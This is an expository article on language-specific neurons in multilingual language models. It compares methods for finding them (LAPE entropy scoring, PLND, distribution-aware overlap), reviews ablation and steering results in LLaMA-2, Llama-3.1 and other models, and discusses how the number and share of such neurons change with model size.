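# Language-specific neurons in multilingual language models and how their share changes with model size

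## Neurons, languages and the question about size

A language-specific neuron is a unit in a multilingual language model that becomes active mainly on text in one language or a few. Many other units respond to several languages or to all of them. To find language-specific neurons, researchers run text in different languages through a model, record which units respond to which text, and then switch the candidates off to see whether the model's performance drops more in one language than in the others. This requires full access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from models whose developers have published the weights.

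*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 31 that responds to Arabic prefixes and grammatical forms, mainly in religious or formal text. The neuron had a perfect score in the test as a detector of Arabic. There were many neurons of this sort, and none controlled the output language by itself.

Researchers disagree about what happens to language-specific neurons as models grow. A bigger model has more neurons, and the extra ones might be used for individual languages, for processing that all languages share, or for both in the same proportions as in a smaller model. Most direct comparisons between sizes date from 2024 and stop at 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

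### Tokens, layers and the feed-forward layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's LLaMA family of open models, builds the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts from small pieces and keeps merging the pair that occurs most often, so common words end up as single tokens. LLaMA splits any character outside the vocabulary into raw bytes, so it can process any script, though a word in a rare script may need many tokens where an English word needs one.

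Training consists of predicting the next token, over and over. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really follow get higher probabilities. Perplexity turns this into a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token i | tokens before i) ), for a text of T tokens.

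A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens, and a higher perplexity means worse predictions.

The model represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, called its hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer design that LLaMA and many later open models use. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so later layers build on a running sum.

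The neurons are in the feed-forward block. In its plain form, which the BLOOM models use, the block computes

output = f(h W₁) W₂,

where h is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. Each column of W₁ belongs to one neuron. The model multiplies the hidden state by that column, which gives a single number, and passes the number through f. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron also has a row in W₂, and the model adds that row, scaled by the activation, to the hidden state. So a neuron detects one pattern and writes one pattern. A plain block usually has 4*d* of them.

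LLaMA uses a gated form, one of several variants that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out:

output = (f(h W₁) ⊗ h W₃) W₂.

Each neuron now has two incoming columns, one in W₁ and one in W₃, and the model multiplies the two resulting numbers (the ⊗ sign). The first number acts as a gate on the second. Shazeer found that the gated variants predicted text better than the plain form, but offered no explanation for the gain. The third table of weights adds parameters, so he cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the total the same.

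The gate complicates the question of when a neuron counts as active. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an entropy score named LAPE for finding such neurons, uses only the first half and counts a neuron as active on a token if f(h W₁) exceeds zero. If the gate's input is 2, LLaMA's f turns it into about 1.76, and if the other half is −3, the neuron passes on about −5.3. It counts as active even though this number is negative. With a gate input of −1, f gives about −0.27, and if the other half is 4, the neuron counts as inactive but still passes on about −1.1. "Inactive" in a gated model therefore means that the gate is closed or nearly closed, and the neuron's output can still be nonzero.

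In an ablation test, researchers set the activations of chosen neurons to zero and measure how much worse the model performs, for instance by how far its perplexity on French rises.

### How one model comes to handle many languages

In this design, the same weights process every token, whatever its language, and the training task never changes. If a neuron helps to predict both English and French text, training may keep it for both. Where the two languages differ, in spelling or word endings, a neuron that serves only one of them can still improve predictions. Tang and colleagues point out that a model can become multilingual without matched translations. Text in several languages is enough, and for some models the amounts were tiny.

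The two model families at the centre of the early work were trained on very different mixes of languages. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that an automatic language classifier identified 89.7% of the training corpus of Meta's LLaMA-2 as English. Another 8.4% had no identifiable language, partly because it included program code. German came next, with 0.17%. BLOOM was built by BigScience, an open collaboration of more than 1,200 people who wanted a multilingual model from the outset. According to *BLOOM* (2022), they started with eight of the world's largest languages and let any group of three or more fluent participants add another if the group took charge of choosing the sources. The final corpus contained 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

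| Language | LLaMA-2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 33.68% |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 18.13% |
| French | 0.16% | 14.46% |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 12.16% |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 3.04% |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 1.39% |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 0.00% |

These are the seven languages Tang and colleagues studied. BLOOM's percentages are shares of the bytes of natural-language text; if program code is included in the total, English falls to 30.0%. LLaMA-2's percentages include unidentified text, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference between the corpora is far too large for that to matter. LLaMA-2's corpus held about 560 times as much English as French, while BLOOM's held a little over twice as much.

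A language with a small percentage of the training data can still have plenty of text (0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens), and a language officially absent from the data may still appear in it. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) set language-specific units in BLOOM 1.7B to the values they typically take for a chosen language. This raised the share of texts the model produced in the chosen language from zero to 86% for German and 97% for Japanese, although BLOOM's corpus officially contains neither. They attribute this to stray German and Japanese text in the corpus, perhaps in documents that carry an English text beside its translation.

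Relating a model's neurons to the languages in its training data is harder for newer models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) counts Llama 2 among the few models with a published language distribution. It estimates the distribution for the others by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and identifying their languages. Meta published a rough data mix for Llama 3.1, with 8% multilingual text, but *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that Meta gave no breakdown by language for the whole corpus.

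### How neurons multiply with size

Tang and colleagues give the total number of neurons for four models. The per-layer figures below follow from dividing by the number of layers.

| Model | Feed-forward form | Layers | Neurons per layer | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | plain | 30 | about 16,400 | about 492,000 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | gated | 32 | about 11,000 | about 352,000 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | gated | 40 | about 13,800 | about 553,000 |
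| LLaMA-2 70B | gated | 80 | about 28,600 | about 2,290,000 |

LLaMA-2 70B has ten times as many parameters as LLaMA-2 7B but only six and a half times as many neurons, because each neuron is also larger. A gated neuron has 3*d* weights, in two incoming columns and one outgoing row, where *d* is the width of the hidden state. This width doubles from 4,096 in the 7B model to 8,192 in the 70B model.

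Increasing model size also changes several things at once. The 70B model is deeper than the 7B model and has a wider hidden state, and its feed-forward layers are wider relative to that state, with about 3.5*d* neurons each compared with 2.7*d* at 7B. With the smaller model's ratio, it would have about 1.75 million neurons. Neuron totals are even harder to compare between model families. BLOOM 7.1B has 40% more neurons than LLaMA-2 7B at nearly the same number of parameters, mostly because its plain feed-forward layers lack the third table of weights found in LLaMA-2's, so each neuron uses fewer parameters.

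The total also depends on which units count as neurons. Kojima and colleagues include units outside the feed-forward hidden layer, which gives LLaMA-2 7B 1,359,872 neurons, nearly four times the figure in the table. A set of 2,000 neurons is 0.57% of the smaller total and 0.15% of the larger one, so a percentage of neurons means little without a definition of which units count.

### Number, share and similarity

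LLaMA-2 70B has roughly 1.9 million more neurons than LLaMA-2 7B. People who argue about what the extra neurons do tend to conflate three quantities: the number of language-specific neurons, their share of all neurons, and how similarly the model responds to the same meaning in different languages.

The number of language-specific neurons can rise while their share of all neurons falls. For example, a small model might have 1,000 neurons, 100 of them language-specific, and a larger one 6,500 neurons, 325 of them language-specific. The larger model has more than three times as many language-specific neurons, but their share is 5% instead of 10%. Whether it seems to devote more or less to individual languages therefore depends on which figure is reported.

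In real models, the number of neurons of a given kind can grow while their share falls, though the measured case isn't about language-specific neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that recur across separately trained models. They counted two neurons in different models as a match if each was the other's closest match over the same 10 million or so tokens. In language models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of recurring neurons grew roughly as the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. The same procedure on untrained networks produced hardly any matches and no trend with size, so the growth isn't a by-product of having more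 neurons to match. These results don't show that language-specific neurons follow the same curve, but they do show that a rising count alone is poor evidence of a rising share.

Similarity, by contrast, concerns the model's activity as a whole. Researchers usually feed a sentence and its translation through the model and compute the cosine between the two lists of activations at a given layer. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a small model has two shared neurons, one French neuron and one Vietnamese neuron. A French sentence produces the activations (2, 2, 1, 0) and its Vietnamese translation produces (2, 2, 0, 1), so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. A larger model has two neurons for each language, and its shared neurons respond more strongly, giving (4, 4, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1). The cosine rises to 32/34, or 0.94, even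 though the share of language-specific neurons has also risen, from half to two thirds.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that larger models dedicate more neurons to single languages. A small model has fewer neurons, so it may use one for a pattern that French and Spanish roughly share, while a large model has enough to use a separate one for each language. If so, neurons assigned to exactly one language should become more common as size grows, and ablating the French neurons of a large model should damage Spanish less than it does in a small one. Tang and colleagues report something close to this, finding that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language. Their remark compares single-language neurons with those that serve two or more languages, so it would still hold if language-specific neurons of all kinds together made up a constant or shrinking share of the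 whole model.

Another answer is that the added neurons mostly strengthen a representation that all languages share. Much of what a model has to learn, such as facts and ways of reasoning, doesn't depend on the language of the text, and learning it once takes less capacity than learning it seven times. If so, as size grows, the share of language-specific neurons should fall and the representations of translations should become more similar, above all in the middle layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found that this similarity rises quickly over the first layers, then declines towards the output. Because this pattern is within one model, testing the claim about size requires the same measurement at several sizes.

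The remaining possibility is that the proportions stay much the same. On this view, the languages in the corpus and the way the model was trained determine how it divides its neurons, and the number of each kind grows roughly in proportion to model size. Two sizes of LLaMA-2 should then resemble each other more than LLaMA-2 7B resembles BLOOM 7.1B, both in the share of language-specific neurons and in where those neurons sit. Kojima and colleagues found some support for the prediction about location. Language-specific neurons clustered in the first and last few layers of all eight models they studied, which ranged from 560 million to 13 billion parameters. But they selected exactly 2,000 neurons per language in every model, so their counts can't show whether the share would have changed.

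## Selecting language-specific neurons by entropy and testing them by ablation

LAPE, the entropy score of Tang and colleagues, has become a common way to find language-specific neurons, and developers of newer methods often compare their results with those from LAPE.

### How LAPE scores a neuron

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model. They mainly used pretrained models rather than chat versions so that later training would not affect the measurement. For each neuron and each language, they recorded the activation probability, which is the fraction of tokens on which the neuron's activation was above zero. LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons, so seven languages give about 16 million probabilities.

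The next step is to divide each of a neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one. Entropy then measures how evenly they spread over the languages. With p for an activation probability and q for its normalised value in language k,

q(k) = p(k) / Σ p, and LAPE = −Σ q(k) ln q(k).

Here are four invented neurons in a test with four languages:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Vietnamese | LAPE |
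|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.40 |

Neuron A's probabilities sum to 0.66, so the normalised values are about 0.909 for French and 0.030 for each of the others. French contributes 0.087 to the entropy and the other three languages contribute 0.106 each, for a total of 0.40 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The maximum for four languages is ln 4, or about 1.39, which occurs when a neuron is equally active in all of them. Neuron C comes close to that maximum even though it is active 1.5 times as often in French as in the other languages.

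Neuron D has the same activation probabilities as neuron A, each divided by 100. It is active on six French tokens in a thousand and almost never otherwise, so zeroing it would usually change little. But dividing by the sum cancels the factor of 100, so D gets exactly the same score as A. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses LAPE to choose neurons for further training, describes the problem this way: neurons that are inactive everywhere trivially achieve low entropy.

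Tang and colleagues handle this with an activity threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. A neuron has to exceed the threshold in at least one language, so A stays and D is excluded. The same threshold determines which languages a selected neuron belongs to. If all three remaining neurons passed the entropy cutoff, A would count as French and B as both French and Spanish. A neuron at 0.60 in French and 0.50 in Spanish would count only as French, even though the two probabilities are close.

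LAPE first applies the activity filter, then keeps the remaining neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) describe this order in *Language Arithmetics*. The selection in LLaMA-2 70B is consistent with it, because it has about 23,000 neurons, a full 1% of the total, and filtering second would have removed some of them. The size of the selection is therefore fixed in advance, as it was for Kojima and colleagues.

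A neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages are in the test. Suppose a neuron is equally active on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian text and silent otherwise. It scores ln 3, or about 1.10, if the test includes all three languages, but if Swedish is the only one of the three included, it scores zero and appears specific to Swedish. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model, with 21 languages. Because the test included both Swedish and Danish, it showed that they shared 290 of the selected neurons, about three quarters of each language's total.

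### Ablation and steering in LLaMA-2 70B

A low entropy score shows that a neuron's activity correlates with a language, but not that the model needs the neuron to handle that language. To test this, Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and measured the model's perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all written after September 2022 so that it couldn't have been in the training data. They also had GPT-4 translate a set of open-ended questions into each language, let the model answer them, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10.

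The table shows the ratings for LLaMA-2 70B. The last two columns come from a steering experiment in which the researchers raised a language's neurons to their average activation for that language and measured how often the model answered in the language of the question.

| Language | Neurons assigned | Rating, intact model | Rating, random neurons zeroed | Rating, own neurons zeroed | Right language, intact | Right language, steered |
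|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,153 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 6,082 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Zeroing the Chinese neurons cut the rating of Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. In one answer to a question in simplified Chinese, the model without its Chinese neurons switched to traditional characters and mixed in English sentences. Random neurons are a fairly weak control, though. Every neuron that LAPE selects is active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language, and most neurons are active far less often, so zeroing a random one usually removes less activity.

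The effect on the other languages is a better measure, but the results are less clear. On average, a language lost 1.39 points when the researchers zeroed its own neurons and 0.63 points when they zeroed another language's. Random ablation never changed a rating by more than 0.26, so most of the 0.63-point loss is probably real damage. French and Spanish are the hardest to separate. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the rating of French answers to 2.57, almost as low as zeroing the French ones did. Tang and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible, but they are referring to perplexity in the smaller LLaMA-2 7B. French and Spanish were linked even by perplexity. When the researchers selected more neurons, up to 10% of the model, and zeroed the French ones, Spanish was the only other language whose perplexity rose much.

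Some spillover is expected because many of the neurons belong to more than one language. The counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500 assignments for 23,000 neurons, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. Roughly 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, and zeroing either set hurt performance in the other language. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the characters the two writing systems share.

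The method selects only 836 neurons for English, against about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that a language as dominant as English is in LLaMA-2 needs fewer neurons of its own. That may be right, but the count doesn't measure how many neurons English uses, because a neuron that the model uses for English and all the other languages has high entropy and isn't selected.

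Steering worked well for choosing the language. It raised the share of Indonesian questions that LLaMA-2 70B answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. The quality of the answers hardly changed. Tang and colleagues' ratings moved by between −0.13 (Vietnamese) and +0.51 (Spanish), and by 0.27 or less in five of the six languages, although they call the improvement remarkable. The neurons seem to affect the language of the answer much more than its quality.

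Getting a model to answer in a different language from the question is harder. In the one example Tang and colleagues give, LLaMA-2 70B answered a Spanish question in fluent Chinese, apart from the first word, "Time", after they zeroed the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this systematically in Llama-3.1-8B with six simple questions in 21 languages. When they suppressed the neurons of the question's language and set the target language's neurons to their average values, 36% of attempts succeeded. Adding the average to the existing activation instead raised this to 42%, and using the top 5% of neurons rather than the top 1% raised it further, to 55%. Success was more common with languages that probably have a lot of training data, such as Chinese and German.

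The distribution of LAPE's neurons across layers depends on the model. In LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer alone accounts for a fifth of all assignments. Layers 5 to 47 have only about a hundred each, and the numbers rise again towards the output, with more than a thousand in each of the last four layers. For BLOOM 7.1B, the tables in Tang and colleagues list only ten assignments across the first ten layers and 1,837 in the last layer. Gurgurov and colleagues also found few selected neurons in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with most in layers 17 to 28.

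Tang and colleagues also tested LAPE against simpler ways of choosing neurons. One method took every neuron that was active on more than 95% of a language's tokens. Another computed entropy from average activation values instead of probabilities. A third fine-tuned copies of the model on one language each to see which parameters changed in some languages but not in others. In LLaMA-2 7B, only zeroing the neurons chosen by LAPE did damage that was mostly confined to the intended language. With average values, for instance, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also hurt Spanish. LAPE produced the same pattern in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2, and the researchers noticed more single-language neurons in larger models during this set of perplexity tests.

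### Measuring the effect of removing a neuron

LAPE takes no account of how strongly an active neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron can be active on 60% of French tokens and add almost nothing to the hidden state. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, start from the effect instead. Their method, Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection or PLND, defines a neuron's importance for a text as the size of the change in its layer's output when the neuron is removed:

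importance = ‖ layer output without the neuron − layer output with it ‖.

A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every document in a collection of web text in that language.

Removing neurons one at a time would take far too long in a model with hundreds of thousands of them, but for the feed-forward layer, the effect of removing each neuron can be computed for the whole layer at once. Each neuron adds its outgoing row of weights, scaled by its activation, to the layer's output. On a single token, removing the neuron therefore changes that output by the absolute value of the activation times the norm of the row. In a gated model, this activation is the full product of the two halves, so PLND also measures what a neuron passes on when LAPE counts it as inactive.

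PLND also covers the attention blocks. Zhao and colleagues define a neuron as any single row or column of a weight matrix, so their percentages can't be compared directly with LAPE's.

The test used two chat models, Vicuna 7B (a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2) and Mistral 7B, which summarised news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their wording matches a reference summary. Removing about 0.13% of the neurons lowered Vicuna's average score from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made no real difference.

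The dramatic collapse isn't good evidence that the neurons are specific to a language. PLND picks neurons whose removal changes the output a lot, so removing them was bound to do more damage than removing random ones. The definition also doesn't require a neuron to be unimportant in other languages, so a neuron needed for every kind of text would meet it in every language.

In an experiment that does compare languages, Zhao and colleagues removed the German, Chinese or Spanish neurons from one part of Vicuna at a time and had it answer questions about a passage, both in that language and in English. When they removed neurons from the first eight layers, average accuracy in the three languages fell from 53.9% to 46.0%, while accuracy in English fell only from 57.5% to 56.5%. Removing neurons from the middle layers hurt both, lowering accuracy to 38.6% in the three languages and 40.9% in English.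 The researchers think this is because the model solves problems in English in its middle layers, whatever language the question is in. It could also mean that many of the neurons PLND finds there aren't specific to any language. The neurons it finds in the early layers fit the label "language-specific" much better, because removing them had little effect on English.

Their fine-tuning results raise a similar doubt. Zhao and colleagues trained only the selected neurons of Mistral 7B on 400 documents in one language, either Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili. The average score over four tasks rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points in the language concerned, while training random neurons gave no gain. But the English score rose by 3.5 points, even though the training text contained no English. They see this as a benefit of assigning neurons to languages. If each neuron really served one language, it's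 hard to see why English should have gained the most.

### Comparing whole activation distributions

For each token, LAPE records only whether a neuron's activation was above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) uses the full range of values, including negative ones. For example, a neuron's activation might always be below zero. In English text, 70% of its values are between −0.28 and −0.2, 20% are between −0.2 and −0.1, and 10% are closer to zero. In French text, the shares for the same ranges are 10%, 20% and 70%. The neuron's values distinguish the two languages quite well, but its activation probability is zero in both.

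The new method measures this with an overlap coefficient. It takes the smaller of the two languages' percentages in each range of values and adds these up. For the invented neuron, this gives 10% + 20% + 10%, an overlap of 0.40. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. In practice, the method sorts the activations from 100,000 tokens per language into a histogram with 400 bins and calculates the overlap for every pair of languages.

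It then splits the languages into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the highest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other. If that overlap is at or below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. A neuron assigned to one language is a single-language neuron, and a neuron assigned to two or three of the seven languages tested (the same seven as in Tang and colleagues' work) is a multi-language neuron. The threshold is the lowest percentile of the overlaps over all neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is 0.40, and 3,626 of roughly 459,000 neurons qualify.

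The new method and LAPE select largely different neurons. Of the 4,587 neurons that LAPE selects in Llama-3.1-8B, only 989 are among the new method's 2,972 single-language neurons. Even if LAPE also selected all 654 of the new method's multi-language neurons, the overlap would be little more than a third of LAPE's neurons.

The paper mostly ablates a neuron by replacing its activation with its average over the other languages, rather than with zero. It measures damage as the rise in a text's negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of perplexity. On Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B, replacing a language's single-language neurons caused an average rise of 1.20 for that language, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.3, and almost no damage to the other languages. The same procedure with LAPE's neurons caused a rise of about 0.57. Per neuron, the damage to the intended language was 4.9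 times as large as with LAPE. To check whether any shift of that size would hurt the model, the paper also moved random neurons by the same number of standard deviations, which caused a rise of only 0.013.

Part of this lead comes from how the neurons were tested. The paper also reports results for zeroing, the test LAPE was designed for. Zeroing LAPE's neurons does slightly more damage in total (0.41 against 0.37 on average), but LAPE selects 50% more neurons, and the new method's advantage per neuron shrinks from 4.9 times to about 2.4. Much of LAPE's total comes from Japanese, and the new method still does better in five of the seven languages. The comparison also seems to use a stricter LAPE than the original. Its seven language sets add up to exactly 4,587 neurons, so each neuron apparently belongs to only one language, whereas Tang and colleagues let a neuron belong to several.

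The new method's advantage is also smaller against a stronger baseline, a variant of LAPE by Zhang and colleagues (2026) whose score also favours neurons with a high activation probability in at least one language. When all methods select the same number of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's ratio of intended to unintended damage is four to eight times that of LAPE, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of the variant.

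The advantage carries over to tasks. Replacing the neurons that the new method selected for a language cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on reading questions in that language by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's neurons, and on school mathematics by 9.4 points, compared with 7.0. The new method is also less affected by a switch to the full output of a gated neuron, which is the product of its two halves. That product is above zero about half of the time in every language, so its activation probabilities carry almost no information about language. LAPE's ratio of intended to unintended damage falls from 23 to 4.5 with the switch, while the new method's falls from 274 to 194.

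The two methods differ most in English. LAPE assigns 61 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to English, and replacing their activations does no measurable harm. The new method assigns 188, and replacing their activations raises the negative log-likelihood of English text by 1.47. Zeroing them changes it by only 0.01, because their activations on English text average about 0.05, which is already close to zero. On the other six languages they average 0.69.

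Many of these "English" neurons, then, are active in the other languages and quiet in English. The method labels them English because it always names a neuron after the smaller group, but they could equally be called neurons for everything except English. The steering results fit this description. Steering the model from English into another language worked 75% of the time with the English neurons that have a negative average on English text, against 1% with LAPE's neurons. In the opposite direction, LAPE's neurons did better, at 97% against 71%. If LLaMA-2 70B also has neurons like these, they would help explain why LAPE found so few for English there. But nobody has run the new method on that model, and even in Llama-3.1-8B, English has far fewer single-language neurons than French or Indonesian.

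The paper gives counts for three models: Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model SmolLM3-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The split between single-language and multi-language neurons looks similar in all three. Each cell below gives the number of single-language neurons, then the number of multi-language neurons that include the language, with the multi-language share of the combined count in brackets.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B |
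|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 / 376 (93%) | 44 / 325 (88%) | 113 / 567 (83%) |
| Japanese | 247 / 371 (60%) | 235 / 337 (59%) | 663 / 546 (45%) |
| Vietnamese | 199 / 148 (43%) | 357 / 161 (31%) | 287 / 181 (39%) |
| English | 188 / 76 (29%) | 152 / 75 (33%) | 120 / 214 (64%) |
| Spanish | 616 / 220 (26%) | 425 / 119 (22%) | 534 / 341 (39%) |
| French | 780 / 198 (20%) | 475 / 133 (22%) | 651 / 331 (34%) |
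| Indonesian | 915 / 84 (8%) | 566 / 76 (12%) | 690 / 196 (22%) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 27 neurons are specific to Chinese alone, and replacing them has no noticeable effect. Replacing the 232 neurons that Chinese shares only with Japanese raises the negative log-likelihood by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. LAPE had already shown an overlap of about a quarter between the two languages in LLaMA-2 70B. English shares more of its neurons in Qwen3-4B than in the other models, most often with Chinese. The authors attribute this to the large role of Chinese in Qwen's training.

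Multi-language neurons make up 18% of all selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 19% in SmolLM3-3B. For Qwen3-4B, the counts by language imply a share between 21% and 28%. The share doesn't rise or fall steadily with parameter count, but the three models come from different developers and have different training data, so they are a poor test of the effect of size.

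## The view that larger models dedicate more neurons to single languages

The argument for this view is based on capacity. Text contains far more patterns worth detecting than a model has neurons, so many neurons in a small model respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the second layer of a 70-million-parameter model that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. Whenever this neuron is active, later layers receive an ambiguous signal, and this interference makes predictions worse. A larger model has more neurons, so training can put such patterns on separate ones. By the same reasoning, a larger model should separate French patterns from similar Spanish ones.

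Dravid and colleagues turned this reasoning into a mathematical model to explain why their recurring neurons grow in number but shrink as a share. They rank patterns by how much they improve the network's predictions, and assume that the importance of the pattern at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. In the model, a network with N neurons represents more than N patterns. Each of the most important patterns has a neuron almost entirely dedicated to it, and the rest are mixed across the remaining neurons. As N grows, patterns further down the ranking get their own neurons, but the number of mixed patterns grows faster. Consistent with this model, the measurements showed that recurring neurons became more selective in larger networks and shifted towards specialised material such as code and mathematics, while the other neurons stayed less selective.

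Under this version of the capacity argument, the number of dedicated neurons should grow with model size, but their share need not. Size may also matter more for some languages than for others. If the training data contain a lot of French, common French patterns rank high and may have their own neurons even in a small model, while patterns from a language that is rare in the data might get their own only in a large one.

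### Dedicated neurons in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for dedicated neurons in seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained at many sizes on the same mostly English text. The models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from about 12,000 to about 524,000 neurons. Because they share training data, differences between them are much easier to attribute to size than differences between, say, Llama and Qwen.

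Their method, sparse probing, asks how few neurons it takes to recognise a property of a text. For languages, they used proceedings of the European Parliament. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained a simple classifier to separate, for example, French passages from all others. The classifier could use at most k neurons, and they reduced k step by step from 256 to 1. They scored it with

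F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the fraction of passages labelled French that really are French, and recall is the fraction of French passages that the classifier finds. If one neuron gives an F1 close to 1, the model has a neuron that tracks French. A neuron with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.5 gets an F1 of only 0.66, perhaps because it responds to something narrower, such as French legal terms.

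The probes covered more than 100 properties in ten groups, including programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, but the pattern varied a lot between properties. Facts about people could be recognised from single neurons only in large enough models. The representation of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest properties of the text, probes limited to a few neurons worked better in the smallest models than in larger ones.

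Gurnee and colleagues group the language of a text with other "context" properties, such as the programming language of a file or the source of a document. For some but not all of these properties, a single neuron that detects the property appeared only in larger models. Their example of this is programming languages, so the result is weaker evidence for a claim about human languages such as French or Spanish.

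French had a dedicated neuron even in the smallest model. Zeroing it raised the model's loss on French text (its average negative log-likelihood) by 8% and had almost no effect on text in other contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The effect was therefore 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons, as one would expect if the number of neurons that handle French grew roughly in proportion to the model and their share stayed the same. But the comparison involves only one neuron at each size, and a larger model may have more neurons that can make up for a lost one.

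The result most favourable to the view is what Gurnee and colleagues call splitting, in which several narrower neurons in a larger model replace one general neuron in a smaller one. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A general French neuron might likewise split into several narrower ones that each respond only to French. The number of single-language neurons would then rise, but the probe would perform worse because the best single neuron would be worse at detecting French as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues offer splitting as an explanation for some of their results and leave a detailed study to future work. Their method also doesn't count how many neurons serve only one language. It finds the few neurons that best identify a language and can miss others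 that carry the same information.

### Languages competing for capacity

The performance of multilingual models provides better evidence for competition between languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages. These models learn by filling in hidden tokens rather than predicting the next one. The researchers then tested how well each model judged the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other.

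Training on 15 languages instead of 7 improved accuracy, especially for languages with little training text, because what a model learned from one language was useful in another. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% for the model trained on 7 languages and 67.7% for the one trained on 100. Conneau and colleagues called this decline the curse of multilinguality and attributed it to the model having less capacity for each language.

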